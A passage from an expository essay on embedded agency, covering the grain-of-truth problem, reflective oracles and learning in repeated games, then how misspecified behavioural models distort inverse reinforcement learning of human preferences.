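A description can also be far shorter than what it describes. A program of a few lines can print the first billion digits of π. Nesov points out that programs with the same behaviour can differ enormously in length, so "smaller" has no clear meaning here. Suppose the agent is a program A, and the world is a program W that contains A′, a different program that behaves exactly like A. A′ is only part of W, so it cannot contain W's full text, but A can. The agent would then have an exact model of a world that includes its own behaviour, although it might still have to discover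 that A′ behaves like A.

Demski and Garrabrant allow for something like this later in *Embedded Agency*, where they write that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very approximately. Nesov accepts that the words "in every detail" are useful in the original argument, though he calls the passage sloppy.

Counting possible states does not by itself rescue the argument, because a Bayesian hypothesis only has to give the right probabilities. A memory of 100 bits has $2^{100}$ possible states, so it cannot have a separate state for each of the $2^{1000}$ possible outcomes of 1,000 fair coin flips. But the hypothesis "every flip is fair" gives the right probabilities in four words. Counting rules out a true hypothesis only if the world has no short description even in terms of probabilities, and nobody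 has shown that about our universe.

The remaining problem concerns computation rather than storage. To apply Bayes' rule, an agent needs $P(e \mid h)$, the probability that each hypothesis gives to the evidence. If Emmy has written down the right laws of physics but cannot calculate what they predict, she doesn't know how much credit to give them when she sees something new. Another commenter, johnswentworth, describes a self-model that a program expands only where a question requires it. adamShimi agreed that such a model can be defined. This leaves open which questions the agent can answer with it, and how quickly.

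Demski and Garrabrant call uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs *logical uncertainty*. A standard Bayesian has none, and adding some brings back the realizability problem. An extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. A computable prior over mathematical claims therefore contains no correct hypothesis. If an agent starts from such a prior and updates on each new proof, its beliefs oscillate wildly instead of settling down.

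A reader of *Embedded World-Models* asks whether a rough self-model would be enough, since people can plan conversations by imagining what a reasonable person would say. Often it would be, because a small error in the model then causes only a small error in the prediction. This no longer holds if the world reacts to the prediction itself.

### A sequence that defeats its predictor

Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road so that the map is wrong. More detail or a larger sheet of paper won't help the mapmaker.

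The mathematical version needs only a sequence of zeros and ones. Let $P$ be any computable predictor, a program that takes the bits so far and returns the probability that the next bit is 1. Now define a sequence $x$ that always continues with whichever bit $P$ considers no more likely than the other:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(1 \mid x_1 \dots x_t) \le \tfrac12 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

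This sequence is computable. To find the next bit, a program runs $P$ on the earlier bits and compares the answer with one half.

$P$ gave each bit that occurred a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit (0.69 nats) per step and at least $n$ bits after $n$ steps.

Suppose now that $P$ is a Bayesian mixture with a grain of truth for $x$, and let $w$ be its prior for the hypothesis that the sequence is $x$. That hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty, so its own loss is zero. By the $\ln(1/w)$ limit derived earlier, the total loss of $P$ can then never exceed $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. Putting the two facts together gives

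$$n \;\le\; \text{loss of } P \text{ after } n \text{ steps} \;\le\; \log_2\frac{1}{w} \qquad \text{for every } n.$$

No fixed number is larger than every $n$, so $w$ must be zero. With a prior of 1/1000 for $x$, for example, the limit would be just under 10 bits, and $P$ would exceed it by the tenth step. Since $P$ could be any computable predictor, no computable predictor has a grain of truth for every computable sequence.

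(The proof assumes that $P$ returns exact fractions. If it returns only better and better approximations, the program for $x$ can ask for an accuracy of $4^{-t}$ when choosing bit $t$. The loss after $n$ steps is then still more than $n-1$ bits, and the contradiction comes one step later at most.)

We can apply this construction to the earlier learner, which assumes a coin has a fixed bias. Its estimate of the chance of heads starts at 1/2, so the sequence begins with heads. The estimate rises to 2/3, so the next flip is tails. That brings the estimate back to 1/2, so the next flip is heads. The flips keep alternating, which is the simple pattern that this learner could never learn. A designer could add alternation to the class, but the construction would then produce some other sequence that the improved learner fails to predict.

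The Solomonoff prior gives positive probability to every computable sequence, which is possible only because the prior is uncomputable. The objection about quines does not apply here, since the program for $x$ is only a few lines longer than the program for $P$. The world must have enough computing power to run the predictor and respond to it. A predictor can have a grain of truth for a large class of sequences generated by much faster programs, but not for all sequences generated by programs as powerful as itself.

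The proof does not show that the actual world is missing from any particular agent's class. A forecast of tomorrow's rain doesn't affect the rain, so a meteorologist's hypotheses could include the true one. A published forecast of share prices is different, because traders read it and act on it. Demski and Garrabrant's general claim that an embedded agent lacks the true universe is therefore stronger than what the proof supports. It is most plausible where the world contains other agents that predict and respond to this one. (Infra-Bayesianism, a theory discussed later, lets an agent leave such parts of the world undescribed.)

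### Learners that predict one another

Game theorists met this problem because every player in a game is part of the other players' world. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published a result about games repeated forever that gives a good reason to want a grain of truth. As Leike and colleagues summarise it, if each player gives positive prior probability to the others' actual policies and acts optimally given its beliefs, play converges to an *ε-Nash equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing policy alone.

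This result depends mainly on the grain of truth assumption, which guarantees that each player's predictions of how play will continue become accurate. Optimal replies to accurate predictions are close to an equilibrium, so the players approach one by learning, without anyone telling them in advance what the others will do.

But the players' policies depend on their priors, so it isn't obvious that anyone can choose priors that satisfy the condition. *New paper* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant worked, illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player always does better in that round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a player thinks its opponent very probably always defects, but may be playing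 tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The player's best policy might be something like defecting until the opponent cooperates, then playing tit for tat.

That policy is not in the class, because one hypothesis never cooperates and the other cooperates from the start. An opponent who considers the same two hypotheses therefore assigns zero probability to this player's actual policy. Adding the policy to both players' classes may not help, because it changes the best reply, and the new best reply may be missing too.

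Later work suggests that the difficulty also arises in larger classes. The economist John Nachbar showed in 1997 that it affects a wide range of repeated games. Roughly, if the players can learn to predict every strategy in a sufficiently varied class, their own best replies fall outside that class.

Matching pennies shows how optimal play can conflict with learning to predict an opponent. Two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. If the player who wants a match thinks the other is even slightly more likely to show heads, the best reply is to show heads with certainty. An optimal player is therefore completely predictable, except when its beliefs are balanced at exactly 50 per cent. An opponent who has learned to predict it will win every round until the player notices and changes. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001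 that when players are unsure of one another's payoffs, there are games in which perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites this result as evidence of how hard it is to satisfy the grain-of-truth condition for any interesting class.

Traditional game theory solves matching pennies with its Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose heads with probability one half. Demski and Garrabrant note that using equilibria this way keeps the players' beliefs consistent by giving them a description of the world. An agent that has to learn about the world instead must start with a hypothesis class that contains the other learners.

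### A class that contains its own agents

If two programs try to predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Alan Turing's related work on the halting problem showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing also studied imaginary devices called *oracles*, which answer questions that ordinary programs cannot. Adding an ordinary oracle doesn't remove the difficulty. It can answer questions about programs without an oracle, but questions about programs that use it require a stronger oracle, and so on.

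Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced *reflective oracles* in 2015 to avoid this hierarchy. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where the program may consult the same oracle. For a program that always outputs a bit, the answer is yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

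Allowing the oracle to answer randomly when the probability exactly equals the threshold prevents paradoxes. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, it is wrong, because the program always outputs 0. Always answering no is also wrong, because the program then always outputs 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so random answers are allowed.

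The program is a version of the sequence $x$ from the proof, with an oracle in place of the predictor. Its output is now a series of fair coin flips instead of a fixed sequence that another predictor could have predicted perfectly. A predictor that gives each bit a probability of 50 per cent still loses one bit per step, but no predictor could do better, so this loss no longer rules out a grain of truth.

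Leike and colleagues build their class from everything that programs with access to random numbers and a reflective oracle can compute. A Bayesian agent has to average over this class and choose the action with the higher expected reward. It can do both by asking the oracle which action is better. If two actions are equally good, the oracle's answer may be random, and either choice is optimal. A program with access to the oracle can therefore compute the agent's policy, so the policy belongs to the class that the agent started with.

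With this class, agents that act on randomly picked hypotheses (Thompson sampling) converge to ε-Nash equilibria in any unknown computable environment with several agents. But MIRI notes that the Bayes-optimal policy, which always takes the action with the highest expected reward, generally doesn't converge to a Nash equilibrium. An agent that follows it may never try the actions that would correct its beliefs. So in an unknown environment, a grain of truth doesn't guarantee that an agent will reach equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's players, by contrast, knew the rules and payoffs of their game, so they only had to learn how the others would play.

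Reflective oracles solve the problem of self-reference but not that of limited computation. No computer can implement one. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents using these oracles still need unlimited processing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs, like AIXI. Leike and colleagues describe their results as purely theoretical, but show that programs can approximate them arbitrarily closely.

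### AIXI's successors in 2025

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) returns to the 2016 construction. Cole Wyeth wrote it with Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, and with Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, who wrote the 2016 paper with one other co-author. In *New Paper on Reflective Oracles and Grain of Truth Problem*, Wyeth says that the new paper "further formalized" the old one.

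An abstract for a University of Waterloo seminar on this work, *Grain of Truth Problem for Bayesian Game Theory and Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the class contains all computable strategies and the Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. It also reports that play converges as Kalai and Lehrer described when the players know which game they are repeating, and that Thompson sampling again leads to ε-Nash equilibria when they don't. The theory also covers agents that predict their own future actions instead of planning them.

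"Limit-computable" means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually reaches or approaches the right answer, without indicating how close it is. The halting problem is limit-computable. A program can guess that another program will run forever, start running it, and change its guess if the other program stops. The final guess is always correct, but while the other program is running, nobody can tell whether the current guess is final.

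An agent built this way would therefore have to act before it knew whether its beliefs had settled. A real machine that acts on its current guess is an ordinary computable predictor, so the earlier proof applies and some computable sequence will defeat it. Improving the approximation changes which sequence defeats it, but there will always be one. The title of Wyeth's related post, *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), fits these agents well, since they are part of their world but have no limits on computation.

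AIXI's hypotheses are about how its environment will respond to its actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which a team mostly at Google published in November 2025, describes agents whose hypotheses are about *universes*. Each universe includes the agent as well as its environment, so these agents predict their own actions too. If the true universe is in the class of hypotheses, their predictions converge to the truth, even if other agents in the environment keep learning and changing.

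Predicting oneself matters because an agent's own choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that thinks the other will cooperate with probability $r$, whatever it does itself, expects $3r$ from cooperating and $5r + (1-r)$, or $1+4r$, from defecting. Defecting is always better. But an agent that expects the other to make the same choice as it does, with probability $q$, compares

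$$\text{cooperate: } 3q \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } q + 5(1-q) = 5 - 4q$$

and cooperates if $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Two identical copies of a program can be sure of making the same choice in the same situation, so they cooperate and get 3 points each instead of 1.

*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Critics object that choosing to cooperate doesn't cause another agent to cooperate, and that an agent should consider only what its choice causes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* sides with the evidential view, and derives an agent's belief that others are similar to it from the Solomonoff prior. A program can specify two copies of the same agent with one description and an instruction to run it twice, but it needs two descriptions for two unrelated agents. Universes with similar agents therefore have shorter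 programs and get higher prior probability.

The first half of the paper assumes a grain of truth and proves that these agents converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal according to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how its behaviour relates to that of others. These beliefs can be wrong about actions that nobody takes. An agent that overestimates how similar its opponent is to itself will cooperate with a defector, at least until it has seen enough defections. The second half uses reflective oracles to build a class of universes that satisfies the assumption and includes all computable universes. An agent that is part of its world can therefore have a grain of truth, provided that the agent and its world can use an oracle that no physical computer could provide.

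### Does a theory of ideal agents say anything about real ones?

Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of rational belief for embedded agents with foundations as strong as those of Bayesianism. *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* (nostalgebraist, 2018), which began as a comment on *Embedded World-Models*, argues that we cannot reasonably want such a theory.

The argument starts with a set $S$ of practical strategies, those that agents can run. According to nostalgebraist, most theories of ideal rationality recommend a rule $R$, which is to find and follow the best strategy in $S$ given your observations, or a weighted average of the good ones. $R$ performs well almost by definition, since it can use any strategy in $S$. But searching through every practical strategy is not practical, so $R$ is usually outside $S$. In Solomonoff's theory, for instance, the strategies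 are computable but the rule for combining them is not.

Any real agent is a single member of $S$. If averaging several models is a good idea, an engineer can build a program that does so, but that program is then one more strategy for $R$ to rank. The theory of $R$ can describe only the extra benefit of averaging in a way that no agent can. According to nostalgebraist, it is also misleading to say that a good agent approximates $R$. A strong chess player will often make the same moves as someone who consults every chess player in the world and gives more weight to those with better records, but the strong player is not following that procedure, even approximately.

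One commenter compares this to saying that we need aeroplanes but not fluid dynamics. The comparison is imperfect because fluid dynamics describes the air, which lets an engineer calculate how a new wing will behave. $R$ is more like a ranking of wings by past performance, which doesn't explain why any of them flies.

The same commenter gives a better example from computer vision. Working out how a depth camera has moved between two scans is very difficult with the ideal formal method. If the programmer assumes that the scans differ mainly by a simple geometric transformation, a method that needs little computation will do. If that method fails, the programmer can check the assumption first. Here the ideal is a precise statement of the task, and it helps because the programmer knows exactly where the practical method departs from it. The commenter also objects, correctly, that Solomonoff's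 theory only covers prediction, not the choice among strategies. But nostalgebraist's argument applies equally well to predictors, because any computable average of predictors is itself a computable predictor.

Another reply uses *minimax*, the ideal method for playing chess. A minimax player considers every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and picks the move with the best result against perfect play. No computer could finish this search, but a program that searches only a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions by a simple rule plays fairly well. Someone who knew only about practical heuristics might not have thought of this shortened search.

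In answer, nostalgebraist points out that one ideal can have many approximations, and that being an approximation doesn't explain why some are better. The example is π, which mathematicians can write as the sum of various infinite series. Take these two:

$$\pi = 4 - \frac43 + \frac45 - \frac47 + \frac49 - \dots \qquad\qquad \pi = 3 + \frac{4}{2\cdot3\cdot4} - \frac{4}{4\cdot5\cdot6} + \frac{4}{6\cdot7\cdot8} - \frac{4}{8\cdot9\cdot10} + \dots$$

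The first five terms add up to 3.340 on the left, an error of 0.2, and 3.140 on the right, an error of 0.002. Both sums cut off a series for π after five terms, so the difference in error must come from the series.

Chess and Go support nostalgebraist on this point. Minimax is equally ideal for both, yet Go programs that searched a few moves ahead and scored the board by hand-written rules remained weak for decades. The method works in chess because simple features of a position, such as which pieces are left, are a good guide to who will win, and nobody could have learned that from the definition of minimax. But minimax still suggested the form of the program, and it defines what the scoring rule should estimate, which is the result under perfect play. The minimax reply therefore shows that ideals can help people design agents, although they don't explain which designs will work.

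Theories of this kind can still be relevant and useful for embedded agents. The proof about the sequence $x$ applies to every computable predictor, and so to every predictor in $S$. An engineer who knows this proof won't waste time looking for a program that can learn every computable pattern.

A rule like $R$ can be practical. A program that averages 1,000 rules for recognising spam is easy to run, and the $\ln(1/w)$ limit guarantees that it predicts nearly as well as the best of them. This is possible because each rule is much simpler than the program that averages them. $R$ becomes impractical when its class includes every program the agent could have been. Reflective oracles make even that class manageable in theory, because they put the optimal policy inside it, but they don't help an engineer choose between two designs for a robot that has no oracle. The engineer can get Bayesian guarantees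 for a real machine by choosing hypotheses simpler than the machine, but the class will then leave out other machines of the same kind.

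## What does the assumption hide when a machine infers what people want?

A machine that infers what people want observes their behaviour but never their values, so it can't check its conclusions about values the way a town can check a flood forecast against the river. If it is wrong about how values lead to behaviour, it can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about what people want.

### From behaviour to a reward function

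In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program has a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

The designer first describes the situation as a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. In an example from the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans, the states are the possible positions of a car, the actions are signals to its controls, and the transition function describes how the car moves. The designer then chooses a class of candidate reward functions, a prior over them, and a *behavioural model*, which is a rule that turns each reward function into a policy.

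The simplest behavioural model is that people act optimally. A common alternative, *Boltzmann rationality*, allows for mistakes but makes costly ones rarer:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward, according to $R$, that a person can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better actions. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the person comes closer to acting optimally. With $\beta = 1$ and two actions, the person takes the better one 73 per cent of the time if its $Q^*$ is higher by 1, and 95 per cent if it is higher by 3.

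The program then applies Bayes' rule to the observed states and actions:

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

Every factor in the product comes from the behavioural model, so an error in that model affects the inference at every step.

### A procrastinator who seems not to care

In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, Alice has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last one. A simplified version shows how a program can mistake her bias for a preference. The program starts with two equally likely hypotheses. If Alice cares about the paper, finishing it is worth 20 points to her, minus 0.2 for each day of delay; if she doesn't care, it is worth nothing. Either way, she loses 1 point by writing it, and the program assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$.

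If Alice cares, working today is only 0.2 points better than working tomorrow, so on each of the first eight days she should wait with a probability of 45 per cent. If she doesn't care, waiting is 1 point better than working, and the probability is 73 per cent. Each day of waiting therefore multiplies the odds that she doesn't care by about 1.6, and after eight days the program assigns a probability of 98 per cent to her not caring. On the ninth day she writes the paper. Someone who cared would almost certainly do so, but someone who didn't would do so 27 per cent of the time, so the program's probability that she doesn't care falls only to 93 per cent.

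She does care, but she gives everything after today only a quarter of its weight. On each of the first eight days, waiting looks 0.7 points better to her than working, because it puts off the effort of writing until tomorrow. Like the program that misread the forgetful patient, this one included the true reward function in its hypothesis class, but its model of her behaviour left out her bias.

Suppose the program instead starts with a 25 per cent probability that Alice cares and doesn't have this bias, and a 25 per cent probability that she cares and does have it. Its confidence that she doesn't care then never goes above 80 per cent, and ends at 52 per cent.

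Steinhardt and Evans ran a fuller simulation, in which the program also had to infer how noisy Alice's choices were. After she had waited six days, the program that ignored her bias assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she finished on the last day, its estimate of the paper's value to her returned to about its starting point, because it now attributed all her choices to noise. A program that allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give too much weight to the near future, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

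### Predicting people without understanding them

Steinhardt and Evans argue that testing how well the program predicts behaviour is a weak way to catch such errors. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that models the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A program that models the goal could get all 100 right, but if it is slightly wrong about how the person pursues the goal, it may mispredict two days and score worse. The two programs would act very differently on this person's behalf. If a short cut to the goal appeared, the first would predict that the person would ignore it.

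One could object that behaviour contains more detail than this. The way someone studies, for instance, might show that they are preparing for an exam. Steinhardt and Evans call the objection reasonable but answer with an example from linguistics. Linguists describe sentences as trees of phrases within phrases, yet programs that used such trees predicted the next word less well than programs that treated a sentence as a chain of words. This example is less decisive now, because researchers have since found traces of sentence structure inside large language models that nobody designed to use it. A good enough predictor of behaviour might likewise come to represent people's goals, but someone would still have to work out which parts of it represent goals and which represent habits or mistakes.

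A program that ignores gaps in a person's knowledge can be misled in the same way as one that ignores a bias. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk, not a drink. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. A person who keeps forgetting a password may seem to enjoy resetting it. The program can also be wrong about which actions are possible. If it thinks a person could have done something they couldn't, it may conclude that they strongly preferred not to do it.

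Even deciding what counts as an action requires assumptions about the mind. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether hitting back is evidence of the pilot's values depends on mental processes that the video doesn't show.

Long-term plans are hard to infer because most available records cover many people briefly instead of a few people for years. If a politician's support rises by 2 points between two polls of different people, perhaps 2 per cent of voters switched to her, or perhaps 6 per cent did and 4 per cent switched away. Similarly, a snapshot of people doing different things may show different plans or different stages of one plan. Internet companies follow individuals for long periods, but mostly online. They may record a student reading course notes every day but not the exam or the job it led to, so the reading may look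 like the goal.

Better data would reduce these problems, but it would not solve one that Steinhardt and Evans describe. Bob is a smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he thinks he would relapse anyway. The hypothesis that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in many situations, including ones that never occur. Most people would still say that he is addicted and that a machine helping him shouldn't offer him cigarettes. One proposal is to give more weight to the choices people make after long thought or expert advice. This may well be sensible, but it is a further assumption about which behaviour reveals values, and observing Bob smoke cannot confirm it.

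### When the truth is in the class but no evidence can find it

Letting a program consider every reward function together with every way of acting on it would not be enough for it to infer what a person wants, even if the program knew exactly what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

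Here, a *planner* is a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour, and it includes all of a person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function together explain a person if they produce exactly that person's behaviour. Suppose Ben orders tea every morning. He may like tea and choose well, he may hate tea and always choose what he likes least, or he may want nothing at all and order tea out of habit. All three explanations fit his orders. In general, any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

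When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any program that describes a full explanation of Ben also determines his behaviour. A few more instructions can extract that behaviour and turn it into the explanation that Ben acts only from habit and wants nothing. The program for this empty explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any full explanation of Ben.

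A few instructions can also reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner aim for the lowest reward instead of the highest. The behaviour stays the same, so every explanation of Ben's behaviour has a counterpart with the opposite reward function that is about as simple.

"About as simple" still allows a difference of a few bits, which matters under the Solomonoff prior. But which of two opposite explanations is shorter can depend on the programming language. No observation can change the odds between them, because both give the same probability to everything Ben does. Asking him doesn't help on its own, since his answer is one more action for the planner to explain.

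Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complicated than the empty one. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to specify the strength of every such bias. People also disagree about what is irrational, both across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier judgements. A proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and finding one would probably solve the original problem.

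The possible harm is large. A policy's *regret* is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that, if any reward function might be the true one, every policy a machine could follow has at least half of the greatest possible regret under some reward function. Suppose one of two options is worth 1 point to Ben and the other −1, and the machine cannot tell which is which. Choosing either one could leave him 2 points worse off than the best choice would, and tossing a coin leaves him 1 point worse off on average.

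This failure differs from misspecification because realizability holds. The program's hypotheses include the truth, with a positive prior. The $\ln(1/w)$ limit also holds, and the program's predictions are excellent. But several hypotheses make the same predictions, so the evidence cannot distinguish between them. Statisticians call such a truth *unidentifiable*. Adding hypotheses, the natural remedy for misspecification, makes this problem worse. When Alice's bias was added to the hypotheses, the program no longer gave a false conclusion high probability, but it ended up close to even odds. If the hypotheses had also included Alice trying to do the opposite of what she wants, nothing she did could have settled what she wants.

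People do judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and that a machine would need some of these "normative assumptions" too. They think fairly weak assumptions may be enough, with data supplying the rest. The designer then has to ask how accurate those assumptions must be.

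### How accurate does the behavioural model have to be?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give exact answers for the standard models. They suppose that a person with true reward function $R^*$ behaves according to a rule $g$, while the learner assumes a rule $f$. With unlimited data, the learner arrives at a reward function $R_h$ that would produce the observed behaviour if $f$ were true:

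$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

The learner tolerates the error if $R_h$ is always good enough. This can mean that $R_h$ and $R^*$ have the same optimal policies, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. Suppose a person likes tea best, then coffee, then ink. A reward function that ranks tea first but ink above coffee meets only the first condition, and a machine that maximises it would choose ink over coffee if tea were unavailable.

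| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if only the best policies matter | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | Fails even without an error |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best actions are the most probable and every action has some chance | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

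(In the last model, a person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.)

The assumption of Boltzmann rationality can therefore be quite wrong without doing harm if only the best policies matter. Someone who orders tea nine times out of ten and otherwise picks at random is not Boltzmann-rational, but the learner will still correctly infer that tea is best, although it will wrongly infer that coffee and ink are equally good. Alice's bias is more serious because it makes the worse action more likely than the better one. On each of the first eight days, she has a 67 per cent chance of waiting.

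None of the standard models is robust to a wrong *discount rate*, usually written $\gamma$, the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Suppose a person with $\gamma = 0.9$ can have 1 point now or 4 points in ten steps. The later reward is worth 4 × 0.9¹⁰, or 1.39 points, to her now, so she is somewhat more likely to choose it. A learner that assumes $\gamma = 0.99$ and knows everything else infers from the same behaviour that the later reward is only 1.54 points. If it then chooses for her between 2 points now and the same later reward in five steps, it takes the 2 points. She would have preferred to wait, because the later reward is worth 2.36 points to her.

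Skalse and Abate prove that this sensitivity affects nearly all natural behavioural models, because some rewards don't affect behaviour. Suppose a person gains 90 points for entering a room and loses 100 for leaving it one step later. At a discount rate of $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is worth exactly 90 points on entering, so the two cancel and the person's behaviour cannot reveal them. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is worth 99 points, so the person does better to avoid the room. A learner with the wrong discount rate can therefore confuse a reward that affects nothing with one that changes the best policy. The only exception is a world in which actions don't influence what happens next.

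They prove a similar result for a wrong transition function. If someone drives over an icy bridge because she underestimates the ice, a learner that assumes she knows the risk may infer that she badly wants to get across.

These results concern exact equivalence, so a tiny error counts the same as a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct discount rate would usually give nearly correct policies, but they leave this case to later work.

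### Small errors and large ones

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small error in the behavioural model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true values of $\theta$, the few numbers that determine the reward function.

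When actions vary continuously, for any data and any assumed model there could be a person whose policy is as close to the model as one likes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred preferences is more than half the largest possible. This person's most probable actions are exactly the ones in the data, so the result doesn't depend on an unlucky sample.

In one of their examples, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a high $\theta$ makes high numbers more rewarding. If the person picks 0.9, the learner infers a high $\theta$. But when $\theta$ is below 0.001, this person is a billion times more likely than the learner thinks to pick a number within a tiny interval around 0.9. For anyone who knew this, picking 0.9 would be strong evidence of a very low $\theta$. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the person picks from it only about once in a thousand times even when $\theta$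 is that low, and the divergence from the learner's model is about 0.02 nats.

Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, since their quirks have to match the data exactly. They rule them out with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. For each action, the logarithm of its probability, drawn as a curve against $\theta$, must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla popular again. Under this condition, they prove that

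$$\text{average squared error in } \theta \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average divergence}.$$

With $c = 0.5$ and a divergence of 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so $\theta$ is typically off by no more than 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the average squared error.

For a wrong discount rate, they prove that the divergence is at most a constant times the error in the rate, but the constant can be very large. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 point, and a rate of 0.99 instead of the true 0.98, their formula gives a divergence that could be as high as 400 nats. The resulting error is therefore guaranteed to disappear as the rate becomes exact, but being off by 0.01 may still be too large a mistake.

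Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in experiments. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could walk to a goal worth an unknown amount above 1 point, or stop at a nearer place worth exactly 1. Lava could trap the person on the way, and 30 per cent of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others cared too little about the future. In both cases the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally to the divergence. The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from a biased or half-trained pilot.

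They then recorded ten people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually changed the learner's model of the pilot from a near-optimal one towards the imitation of the human players, the learner's estimate of the landing pad's position improved. This is evidence that ordinary human errors need not be disastrous. But each experiment had only one unknown number, and the learner was given the kind of reward to look for, so realizability held for the reward. A machine learning what people value would not be given that information.

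Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise how Hong and colleagues measure reward errors. Giving tea 0.01 points and coffee −0.01 is numerically very close to the reverse, which expresses the opposite preference, but far from giving tea 100 and coffee −100, which expresses the same one. They instead use a distance that ignores scale and any part of a reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies. This distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies alike, and never more than 1. They also object that the earlier work assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which real problems seldom have, and that nobody knows when strong log-concavity holds.

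The answer is much worse with the new distance. A behavioural model is continuous if tiny changes in reward cause only tiny changes in behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that if the class includes all reward functions of some fixed size, no continuous model can guarantee an error below 1, however small the error in the observed behaviour.

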